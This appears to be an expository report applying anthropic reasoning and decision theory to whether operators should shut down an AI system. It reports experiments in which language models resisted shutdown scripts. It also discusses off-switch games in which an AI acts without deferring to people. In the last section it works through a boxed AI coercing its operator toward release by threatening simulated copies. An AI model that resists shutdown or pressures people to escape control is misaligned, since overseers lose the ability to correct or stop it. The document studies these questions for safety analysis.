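# Counting observers when deciding whether to shut down an AI system

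## The shutdown decision and the ways of counting observers

Anthropic reasoning, which is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic, is reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer of a certain kind. Astronomers use it to ask what life on Earth implies about life elsewhere, and philosophers use it on puzzles about copying and memory loss. It bears on the shutdown of an AI system when whoever decides cannot tell which of many observers they are. The same software may be running in many places under operators with the same evidence, or the universe may be so large that it contains exact duplicates of the whole scene. The decider then needs a rule for weighting these possibilities, and different rules can lead to different actions. Most writing on anthropic reasoning concerns other cases, so this section applies its general results to shutdown.

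### The payoffs and the two deciders

An example with invented numbers shows how much can hang on the weighting. Shutting the AI system down pays 0. Letting it run pays +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful. The expected payoff of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so if p is the probability of harm, letting the system run is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

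The value of running is above zero only when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. At p = 5 percent, running is worth 4.5; at 10 percent it is worth −1, and shutdown is better. Because the payoffs are fixed, the decision depends only on p, which a rule for counting observers can change. If the probability of harm is 6 percent, for example, running is worth 3.4. A rule that doubles the odds of harm, from 6:94 to 12:94, raises the probability to 11.3 percent and lowers the value of running to about −2.5.

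The obvious decider is a human operator who can switch the AI system off. The system can be one too, if it can register that people may switch it off and can interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets out the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. (Talk of what such an agent prefers or believes is shorthand for how it acts.) In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which makes one less likely, or try to cause a press, which makes one more likely. He proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. His other theorems suggest that an agent discriminating enough to be useful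 will often have one of these preferences, and that a patient agent will accept losses early on to influence the button later. Proposals for agents that are neutral about shutdown try to break one of the conditions behind these results.

It is much less clear how often real systems would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting resistance in catastrophic situations needs further premises, since an agent whose goals include human welfare would have something to lose from a catastrophe. He is also cautious about the experiments. In what he describes as the most comprehensive one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent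 of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. These experiments justify treating the AI as a possible decider, but they are a poor guide to what it would do when the stakes are high, because none of the tasks involved serious harm.

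The operator and the model may also have different observers to count. The operator's relevant duplicates are other operators with the same evidence, while the model's are other instances with the same inputs. Since one operator can supervise a thousand running instances of a model, the two counts may differ, and so may the probabilities of harm based on them.

### When an AI has a reason to defer

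*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the AI's side of the decision as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, which gives the human a utility U; do nothing, which gives 0; or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what U is. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so neither of the robot's other options has a higher expected utility than deferring. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, deferring is strictly the best choice. The shutdown payoffs above are not from the paper, but they fit the game. With a 5 percent probability of harm, acting is worth 4.5, doing nothing 0, and deferring to a human who can tell whether the system is safe 0.95 × 10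 = 9.5.

That last condition matters a lot, because an operator who is as unsure about the system as the system is about itself cannot supply those 5 extra units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also examined humans who choose badly. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. More generally, a robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational, and the more error-prone the human is, the more uncertain the robot must be for deferring to be worthwhile.

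Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for an AI assistant to act without asking. In the example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, and it considers every value of her utility between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Asking first has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she prefers. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds roughly 1.2 percent, booking without asking has the higher expected utility. Neth also notes that the original result assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities by the standard rule of conditionalization. Even an approximation to that rule is hard to compute, and an agent with some doubt about its own future updating can rationally turn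 down free information.

The result is weaker when the AI has private information, even if the human is fully rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant about to run code that deletes some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always waits for approval, their best expected payoff together is 1. If it runs the older type of code without asking and waits only with the newer type, which can crash an old system, they get 7/4. The researchers prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human would learn nothing new from the AI's observations, but they also find cases in which giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. Like the original game, theirs assumes that the two players share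 the same payoffs and that getting the human's feedback doesn't reduce them.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a more favourable result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, which they extended later that year in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, the robot has to learn the human's utility from the preferences she expresses. It always remains under supervision if she is rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot must explicitly represent its own uncertainty about her utility to remain under supervision, but this is not sufficient. They add that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable may reverse her choice from one occasion to the next, which makes her look less rational to the robot than she is.

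All these models start with one human, one robot and a probability distribution for U that the robot already has. If the decider could be any of several observers, it is no longer obvious where that distribution should come from.

### Weights for observers

An observer is in the same position as the decider if the two have identical evidence, so the decider could be either one. A measure is a rule that gives weights to observers or to outcomes. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities, provided that the total is finite and greater than zero. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, uses this idea to put the main theories into a single formula, in which they differ only in the weights. For each observer in the decider's position, the observer's weight is multiplied by the prior probability of the observer's world. The probability of a hypothesis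 is the sum of these products over the worlds where the hypothesis holds, divided by their sum over all worlds.

One choice of weights is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, states it as the principle that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in a set called their reference class. Gunter's formula gives each member of the class the weight 1/N, where N is the number of members in that member's world, so a world gets no advantage merely from containing more of them.

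The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis by how many observers in your position it contains, so every such observer gets a weight of 1, whichever world they live in. Armstrong (2011) uses the name this way in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Bostrom uses it for a narrower principle, and in his terms, Armstrong's SIA combines SIA with the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

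SSA and SIA give different answers in Armstrong's incubator example. A machine tosses a fair coin. After heads it creates one person, in room 1; after tails it creates two identical people, in rooms 1 and 2. The rooms look the same from inside, and someone who wakes up in one of them must assign a probability to heads. Under SSA, with the created people as the reference class, the single person after heads has weight 1 and each person after tails has weight 1/2. The total weight is the same for heads and tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA, all three possible people have equal weight and only one of them is created after heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

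The table adds a variation, not from Armstrong, in which the reference class also includes 98 staff. They are present whichever way the coin lands, and they know they are not in the rooms.

| Rule | Weight of the person after heads | Weight of each person after tails | Probability of heads | Probability of heads after learning "this is room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, created people only | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
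| SSA, created people and 98 staff | 1/99 | 1/100 | about 0.336 | about 0.503 |
| SIA | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Including the staff in the reference class moves the SSA answer from one half to nearly one third, even though they have no evidence about the coin that the person in the room lacks, and nobody in the room could mistake themselves for one of the staff. This is the reference class problem, which Bostrom leaves open in his paper. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, observed that the answer no longer depends on the reference class if you accept both SSA and SIA, because the size of the class cancels out, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your observations.

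Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to address the problem without SIA's preference for large populations. They multiply the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person from the reference class. They claim that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough, but they argue for this intuitively and leave the formal theory to later work. The incubator case only partly fits the claim. The answer approaches 1/3 as the number of staff grows, but someone who sees no reason to count the staff will still say 1/2.

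SIA avoids the choice of reference class, but it favours any theory on which more observers share your position. A philosopher could therefore become nearly certain that the universe is heavily populated before any astronomer had checked. Bostrom calls this the presumptuous philosopher problem and considers it fatal to SIA. Gunter still prefers SIA because its choice of weights is simpler and less arbitrary. Armstrong doesn't choose between the probabilities and instead looks directly for the right decision. This approach is close to the policy view, on which one picks the rule that does best if every observer in the same position follows it.

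### Infinitely many observers

Equal weights are impossible when a countable infinity of observers are in the decider's position, meaning infinitely many that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each observer would have the same weight c. If c is zero, the weights sum to zero. If c is positive, the first n observers have a total weight of nc, which exceeds 1 once n is greater than 1/c. The weights therefore cannot sum to one, so there is no uniform probability distribution over a countable infinity.

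The proof relies on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a whole equals the sum of the probabilities of its separate parts, even if there are infinitely many. Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, traces the difficulties of probability in cosmology to this axiom. Unequal weights avoid the problem because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on sum to one. But then the observer numbered 1 carries half of the total weight, and the observers' shared evidence does not determine who that should be. Counting proportions does not help either. If infinitely many operators face a safe system and infinitely many face a harmful one, dividing one infinity by the other gives no value of p to compare with 1/11.

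SIA has a problem even before the decider asks which observer they are. Gunter notes that if one hypothesis implies infinitely many observers in the decider's position and its rival implies only finitely many, SIA gives the infinite hypothesis a probability of 1. Physical evidence for either hypothesis then hardly matters.

Flat or open space is infinite if it has the simplest topology, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that recent evidence pointed to such a universe. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (Olum 2012) gives another reason to think space is infinite, which is that inflation, a phase of extremely rapid expansion, typically continues forever somewhere and so produces an infinite volume of regions like ours.

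To get predictions out of such a universe, cosmologists have to choose a measure, often one that counts observers up to a finite boundary and then moves the boundary outwards. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) instead restricts the count to a single patch of spacetime, which also keeps it finite. Cosmologists don't agree on the right method, and *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) describes the measure problem as not fully solved, although most approaches lead to similar conclusions.

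Anyone deciding whether to shut down an AI system therefore faces three questions. The first is which measure to use for the probability of harm, since SSA and SIA can put it on opposite sides of 1/11. The second is whether a theory of the whole universe may change that probability at all, or whether any acceptable measure must leave ordinary local odds and choices unchanged. The third is whether the expected payoff of letting the system run still has a definite value if the number of observers has no upper limit.

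## One operator among a finite number of copies

Even when the number of observers is finite and an operator can calculate every weight and payoff exactly, SSA and SIA can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a developer either completes a safety review of its AI system or skips it. If it completes the review, the system is safe and has one operator. If it skips the review, the system is harmful and has ten operators, who work in separate rooms and have identical evidence. Every operator knows this setup, and the prior probability of harm is 5 percent. The payoffs are again 0 for shutdown, +10 for running a safe system and −100 for running a harmful one. The numbers are invented, and none of the works discussed below applies its results to this case.

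Under SSA, with only these operators in the reference class, the operator in the safe world has weight 1 and each of the ten in the harmful world has weight 1/10. The probability of harm therefore stays at 5 percent. Running the system has an expected value of +4.5, so the operator should let it run. Under SIA, every possible operator has weight 1. The harmful world counts for 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the safe world for 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the probability of harm is 0.5/1.45, or 34.5 percent. Running the system then has an expected value of −27.9, so the operator should shut it down.

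Under SIA, two operators in the harmful world are enough to reverse the decision. The probability of harm is then 9.5 percent, just above the threshold of 1/11, and running the system is worth about −0.5. The SSA answer depends on the reference class, as it did in the incubator example. With ten operators in the harmful world and a class that also includes 98 bystanders who exist in both worlds, the probability of harm under SSA is 32.5 percent and the value of running the system is −25.8.

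### What each operator controls

These calculations treat the operator as deciding alone. But operators with the same evidence and reasoning will make the same decision, so in the harmful world either all ten run the system or all ten shut it down. On the policy view, the operator therefore evaluates one rule for all of them, using the ordinary 5 percent probability.

If each operator has her own copy of the AI and the payoffs add up, a policy of running is worth

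0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 × (−100) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5,

so the operators should shut their systems down. If all ten operators share one AI, the harm happens only once. The policy is then worth 9.5 − 5 = +4.5, and they should let it run.

With separate AIs, SIA always recommends the same action as the policy view, because the SIA value (−27.9) is the policy value (−40.5) divided by the expected number of operators (1.45). With a shared AI, the two disagree if each operator counts the whole loss of 100 as the result of her own decision. SIA already gives the harmful world ten times the weight because it contains ten operators, even though it contains only one AI that can do harm.

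Dividing responsibility among the copies removes the disagreement. If each of the ten operators counts a tenth of the loss, each counts a loss of 10 from running in the harmful world, and the SIA value of running is (0.95 × 10 − 0.5 × 10)/1.45, or about +3.1. Multiplying this by 1.45 gives the policy value of +4.5. The operators can choose correctly without dividing the loss exactly equally, but running has a positive SIA value only if each operator counts less than 19 of the 100 units of harm.

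Whether this division is justified depends partly on how the switches work. If the system picks one of the ten switches at random and ignores the rest, each operator has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, so a tenth of the loss is the expected effect of her choice. If any one switch can stop the AI, an operator who expects the other nine to let it run could prevent the entire loss.

### Anthropic decision theory

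Armstrong builds his approach, anthropic decision theory, on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the awakenings apart. Halfers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, which corresponds to SSA with only her awakenings in the reference class. Thirders say 1/3, which corresponds to SIA.

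Armstrong turns this into a decision by offering Beauty, at every awakening, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She has to decide the highest price she would pay. If she wants the largest total profit for some cause, a policy of buying at price x has an expected value of

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

because after tails she buys twice. She should buy at any price below 2/3. This uses only the fair coin and her own goals, so a halfer and a thirder can both accept the calculation.

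But it describes what Beauty would want on Sunday, and she makes the purchase later. Under Armstrong's first principle, consistency over time, an agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. People already do this by putting money in escrow or making public promises.

The ten operators may never have been one person who could plan for all of them, as Beauty could on Sunday. Armstrong therefore adds a second principle, that the history of a problem is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. He defends it by imagining that Beauty wakes with no memory of Sunday and someone offers to sell the memory back to her. She shouldn't pay, because she would learn nothing that bears on the coupon. By the same principle, the operators should choose as if they had once been one person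 who planned for all ten rooms.

Armstrong's third principle matters when the copies are selfish. Under it, agents should decide the same way in two situations if both allow the same combinations of decisions by the copies and each combination gives every agent the same utility in both. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist, who counts only what her own act brings about, could object that this assumes the copies' decisions are linked. He answers that such an agent would still want her future copies to follow the principle.

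The answer can depend on what the copies value, even when the coin and the evidence stay the same. An agent that cares about total welfare pays up to 2/3 for the coupon. One that cares about the copies' average welfare pays only up to 1/2, because two gains of 1 − x have the same average as one. Selfish agents can do either, depending on what they count as themselves. Armstrong gives the possible copies different names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that after heads only one of them exists, each with the same probability. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty doesn't care about a world where only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish one cares about whichever of them exists after heads, but only about herself after tails.

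The table applies the same distinctions to the ten operators, each of whom has a separate AI. Each payoff is a gain or loss to the operator herself, and each of the ten is assumed to be equally likely to be the single operator in the safe world.

| What the agent values | Highest price for the coupon | Value of running under the ten-operator policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 2/3 | −40.5 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 | +4.5 |
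| Herself, physically selfish | 2/3 | −4.05 |
| Herself, psychologically selfish | 1/2 | +4.5 |

For real shutdown decisions, the total is usually the relevant figure. Ten harmful systems would injure ten groups of people, and each group's injuries would be as serious as if only one operator had made the mistake. Averaging would be appropriate if the payoffs were the operators' own rewards and only the typical reward mattered.

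Averaging also has a problem like that of choosing a reference class. Suppose Beauty averages over the copies and 98 other people whose welfare the coupon doesn't affect. The most she would pay for the coupon rises from 0.5 to about 0.664, which is also SSA's probability of tails in the incubator example when the reference class includes 98 staff. Armstrong identifies the reference class with the people the agent cares about, so a disagreement about whom to count becomes a disagreement about values.

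The argument from identical copies doesn't cover real operators, who are never exactly alike. For such cases Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. If two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, so the belief is true. Believing they will choose differently leads both to defect, which makes that belief false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

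In one of Armstrong's examples, each copy of Beauty has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence above its face value. The copies can still rely on making the same choice if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it, but not in between. The theory also lacks a rule for dividing the gains when agents prefer different linkings, and Armstrong sets that negotiation aside. He presents this extension as a practical proposal, without claiming it is the ideal decision theory.

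### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Armstrong's version of the presumptuous philosopher objection to SIA, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. The philosopher uses SIA and accepts bets on the larger number at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even when strong experimental evidence favors the smaller number.

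Armstrong points out that the argument needs more philosophers in the larger universe, not just more people. If each universe contains exactly one philosopher, being an observer at all favours the larger universe, but being the philosopher favours the smaller one by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. He therefore supposes one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger.

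A philosopher who cares about total welfare should still accept the extreme odds. In the larger universe, a trillion trillion philosophers make the same bet, so each unit won or lost there counts a trillion trillion times. A selfish philosopher gains only once from guessing correctly and, according to Armstrong, should bet at even odds. The two types can live in the same universe without affecting each other's choices, because they would decide differently even if both believed their decisions were linked.

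This resolves the paradox for a psychologically selfish philosopher. But by Armstrong's own definitions, a physically selfish one should still bet at SIA odds, because he doesn't care about bets in worlds where he doesn't exist. He would certainly exist in the larger universe, but would have only a tiny chance of being the one philosopher in the smaller universe.

The operators' case shows why it helps to separate the stakes from the beliefs. Suppose the prior probability of harm is one in a million, but the harmful world has ten million operators. SIA raises the probability of harm to about 91 percent. If every operator has a separate AI, shutting down is easy to defend without the 91 percent figure, because a one-in-a-million risk of ten million disasters outweighs a gain of 10. If they all share one AI, they should run it under the policy view, because the expected loss is only 0.0001.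 An SIA operator who took full responsibility would still shut it down, and her reasoning seems presumptuous in this case.

### Betting on the coin

Philosophers have tried to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders by asking who would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, known as a Dutch book. *Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) uses this method to argue for 1/3. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. After heads, she loses 15 on Sunday's bet and wins 10 on the other, for a net loss of 5. After tails, she wins 15 on Sunday's bet but loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

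A halfer thinks each bet is fair when it is offered. If she is a causal decision theorist, she considers only the bet in front of her, so a tiny bonus would make her accept all of them. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening, so she expects accepting to lose her 20 after tails and gain her 10 after heads. Even with a probability of 1/2 for heads, this is an expected loss of 5, so she refuses.

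*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes how Briggs generalised this point in 2010. Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from a sure loss if Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Let C be the ordinary probability of a world, N the number of awakenings in it, and X the net payoff of the bet at each awakening. Both kinds of agent accept a bet exactly when the sum of C × N × X over all worlds is positive. The thirder multiplies the probability by N, and the evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by N. If we replace awakenings with operators and treat the ten separate AIs as the bet, the sum is the policy value of −40.5.

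| Probability rule | Decision theory | Safe from sure loss when all awakenings are identical? | Value of running, ten separate AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer (SSA) | Causal | No | +4.5 |
| Halfer (SSA) | Evidential | Yes | −40.5 |
| Thirder (SIA) | Causal | Yes | −27.9 |
| Thirder (SIA) | Evidential | No | −338.3 |

An evidential thirder counts the copies twice. She still makes the right choice in the table, but not in every case. If the prior probability of harm is 0.5 percent, a policy of running ten separate AIs is worth 9.95 − 5 = +4.95. She multiplies both the probability and the loss by ten, gets about −38.3, and shuts down systems she should have left running.

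Halfers can therefore defend their position by rejecting causal decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does this, arguing that the theory is unsuitable for the problem because it lets Beauty suppose that she might choose differently on the other day. Armstrong instead questions the betting arguments' assumption that Beauty's later selves keep her commitments and pool their winnings. That assumption is reasonable if she has one bank account but may not be if the copies are separate people.

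### When the copies share a switch

A decision rule can also earn more money for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its probabilities. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) shows this with a game in which Beauty wakes exactly three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist who expects to press the same button on both other days. Whichever button that is, pressing Right now earns her $100 more. She reasons this way every time and ends up with $100, whereas pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

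The game contains no coin, so the mistake can't come from a disputed probability. Conitzer then adds a coin that has a 99 percent chance of leading to this game and a 1 percent chance of leading to a game that pays $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty who mistakenly reversed those probabilities would press Left and earn more on average than one who got them right.

Conitzer proves that in a simpler class of games, which he calls additive, a causal thirder always maximises the payoff expected in advance, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. In these games, earlier actions don't change the number of awakenings or what Beauty knows at them, and each action contributes to the payoff independently of the others. The case of ten operators with separate AIs is additive, and so is the case where ten operators share an AI and only one randomly chosen switch works.

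The case is no longer additive if any one of the ten switches can stop the shared AI. Suppose an SIA operator who uses causal decision theory expects the others to let the AI run. She believes pressing her switch would prevent the whole loss, so letting the AI run is worth −27.9 to her and she presses. If all the operators do this, the payoff is 0, less than the +4.5 from letting the AI run. But if she expects the others to press, her press makes no difference in the harmful world and loses the gain of 10 in the safe one, so she lets the AI run.

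The operators can do better by choosing at random. If each independently lets the AI run with probability r, the expected payoff is

0.95 × 10r − 0.05 × 100r¹⁰ = 9.5r − 5r¹⁰.

This reaches its maximum of about 7.1 when r is about 0.83. The single operator in the safe world then shuts the AI down about 17 percent of the time, while at least one of the ten operators in the harmful world shuts it down about 84 percent of the time. Randomising works because the harmful world has more operators, even though none of them knows that she is in it.

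*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies problems of this kind in general. An agent has imperfect recall if, at one decision, it lacks information it had at an earlier one. The paper suggests that several instances of an AI with the same source code can count as one such agent, since each instance lacks what the others know. It examines two ways of checking a plan, building on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022).

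The first approach combines causal decision theory with a general form of thirding. The agent asks whether changing one decision would help if it kept to the plan everywhere else. The second combines evidential decision theory with a general form of double halving, the view that the probability of heads is 1/2 when Beauty wakes and stays 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. The agent asks whether it would help to make the same change at every decision point it can't tell apart from the current one. The plan with the highest expected payoff in advance passes both tests. In the shared-switch case, when r is about 0.83, an SIA operator who uses causal decision theory gains nothing by changing her own choice, and an evidential halfer gains nothing by changing everyone's.

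Passing the causal or evidential test doesn't guarantee that a plan is the best one. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even in games with only one kind of decision point and at most three moves in a row, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Finding a plan that passes the evidential test is also NP-hard. A plan passes the causal test when, to a first approximation, no small change in the probabilities of its actions improves the payoff, so standard methods of gradual improvement can search for such plans. Someone who programs many instances of an AI may therefore have to settle for a plan that passes the causal test but isn't the best.

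### Operators who are alike but distinguishable

Evidential decision theory matches the policy view only when a choice is evidence about copies with exactly the same information. Conitzer shows what can go wrong if the choice is also evidence about people in similar but distinguishable positions. In one version of his argument, two psychological twins, White and Black, know their own names and share a bank account but can't communicate. There is a 1/4 chance that only White wakes, a 1/4 chance that only Black wakes, and a 1/2 chance that both do.

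Before going to sleep, each twin buys a bet that costs 10 and pays 21 if only one of them wakes. Whoever wakes can buy a second bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if both have woken. If both twins wake and buy the second bet, together they lose 20 on the first pair of bets and gain 18 on the second, a net loss of 2. If only one wakes and buys the second bet, together they gain 22 on the first pair and lose 24 on the second bet, which is also a net loss of 2.

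When White wakes, she assigns a probability of 2/3 to Black also being awake. Halfers and thirders agree about this, since White wakes once in each world that remains possible. A causal decision theorist expects the second bet to pay back 22 for the 24 it costs, so she refuses it. An evidential decision theorist assumes that Black will decide as she does, expects 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4, and accepts. She goes wrong by leaving out the world where Black wakes alone and loses the bet. Calculated before the experiment, the average result of always buying the second bet is a loss of 3.

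Evidential decision theorists could avoid the loss by refusing to treat White's decision as evidence about Black's. Conitzer finds this implausible. If Kim is kind to someone on her left, we'd expect her to be kind to someone on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the sides. He also notes that White would still accept the bet if she were only 99 percent confident that Black would make the same choice. Operators who see different site names on their screens but otherwise have the same evidence and training are safer choosing the policy before they look at the site name.

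### The probabilities in a formal framework

The decision may not require a choice between SSA and SIA, but an operator may also want to know how likely harm is. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, shows that the standard axioms of probability can describe both answers. He distinguishes a classical observer, who exists whatever happens in the experiment, from an anthropic observer, whose existence or number depends on the outcome. The classical observer assigns probabilities to the possible worlds, and the anthropic observer assigns them to combinations of a world and a location in it. The anthropic observer's probabilities don't follow automatically from the classical observer's, so Barlow proposes four principles to connect them:

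- An anthropic observer gives probability zero to anything the classical observer considers to have probability zero, and is certain of being in an occupied location.
- An observer who learns which locations are occupied considers each of them equally likely to be their own.
- A classical and an anthropic observer who have shared all their information agree about the probabilities of the possible worlds.
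- An anthropic observer keeps the classical probabilities of the worlds, given that at least one anthropic observer exists.

Barlow proves that all four principles can hold together only if every world that has anthropic observers has the same number of them. If the number varies, the first three principles lead to the thirder's probabilities, under a condition that every example he has seen in the literature meets. The thirder multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers and divides by the expected number. Keeping the fourth principle and giving up agreement between observers who share their information leads naturally to the halfer's probabilities.

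Suppose the ten operators in the harmful world work in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and the operator in the safe world is always in room 1. An inspector who doesn't know whether the system is safe calls room 1, and someone answers. Room 1 is occupied in both worlds, so his probability of harm remains 5 percent. A thirder in room 1 lowers her probability from 34.5 to 5 percent when she learns her room number, so she agrees with the inspector. A halfer lowers hers from 5 to about 0.5 percent, so she disagrees with him even though they have the same information.

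Barlow also discusses an example by John Pittard in which four people take part in an experiment and one of them, chosen at random, is the Waker. The Waker wakes three times in the night, once with each of the others, and everyone forgets each awakening. When two people wake together, they have the same information about which of them is the Waker. A thirder gives each of them a 1/2 probability of being the Waker. If both are halfers, each gives herself 1/4 and the other 3/4. Pittard nevertheless accepts the halfer position.

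Barlow considers these disagreements more immediate and fundamental than the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, although a thirder in his framework would also need extraordinary evidence to accept that a universe is small. He doesn't think bets can settle the question, because their value to Beauty depends on how she regards her copies' gains and losses.

### Utility without anthropic probability

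An objection to anthropic decision theory is that it replaces probability with a way of counting utility. A self-interested person would normally multiply what happens to each person she might be by the probability of being that person. Anthropic decision theory instead combines the utilities of all the copies in a world, for example by adding or averaging them, and weights the result by the ordinary probability of that world. Averaging might not give a selfish person what she wants. If she has a 1/3 chance of being each of the three possible people in the incubator, a coupon that pays 1 after tails is worth 2/3 to her. If the chances are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, it is worth 1/2. Averaging gives a value of 1/2 in both cases because the coin is fair.

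The reply is that these two cases have the same coin and the same people, and differ only in whether the person uses SIA or SSA. That is the question in dispute, so the cases can't show that averaging gives the wrong answer. Adding and averaging are also real preferences about outcomes. An operator who wants to minimise total harm is maximising the expectation of an ordinary utility function when she calculates −40.5.

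She can still learn from evidence under this theory, which Armstrong notes is compatible with standard Bayesian updating. Suppose a test gives every operator the same result, which is clean 90 percent of the time if the system is safe and 10 percent of the time if it is harmful. A clean result lowers the ordinary probability of harm from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. With ten separate AIs, the value of running rises from −40.5 to about +4.1, so the operators should let them run.

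This reply is convincing when the stakes depend on the number of AIs and the people they could harm. It works less well for selfish agents. Armstrong considers selfishness an unstable idea, because an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have reason to do so. A halfer may also refuse to judge a choice by what would have been best in advance. Conitzer acknowledges that she could choose to maximise the payoff she expects once she is awake, even if her Sunday self would have wanted something else. An operator who has to report the probability of harm to a regulator still needs to choose between 5 and 34.5 percent, since anthropic decision theory covers only whether to shut the system down.

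## Simulated copies as threat and as deterrent

The ten operators had copies because a developer skipped a safety review, not because anyone wanted to influence them. But someone could copy a decider, or claim to have done so, to change the decision. A confined AI might try this on the operator who can release it or shut it down. People might also try it on an AI that is about to take over, by giving it reason to suspect that its world is a simulation under their control. The works below discuss release and takeover. The applications to shutdown and the numerical examples are this report's additions unless a source is named.

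### The boxed AI's threat

In Armstrong's post *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010), an AI can communicate only through a text terminal, and an operator called Dave can let it out. The AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of Dave and torture each for a thousand subjective years if he refuses. Each copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, relive his experiences since then, and be tortured only if it also refuses. Because the copies' experiences would match his own, Dave can no longer be sure that he is outside the box.

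Suppose there are N copies, torture does harm T to each, and the operator would suffer harm L if the real AI got out. A self-interested operator who gives all N + 1 people equal weight has a probability of N/(N + 1) of being a copy. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of NT/(N + 1). Agreeing costs only L/(N + 1), because a copy who agrees releases nothing. The operator yields when

L/(N + 1) < NT/(N + 1), or L < NT.

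If releasing the AI is a thousand times as bad for the operator as the torture, 1,001 simulated copies are enough. The AI can strengthen its threat by adding copies, without threatening worse torture.

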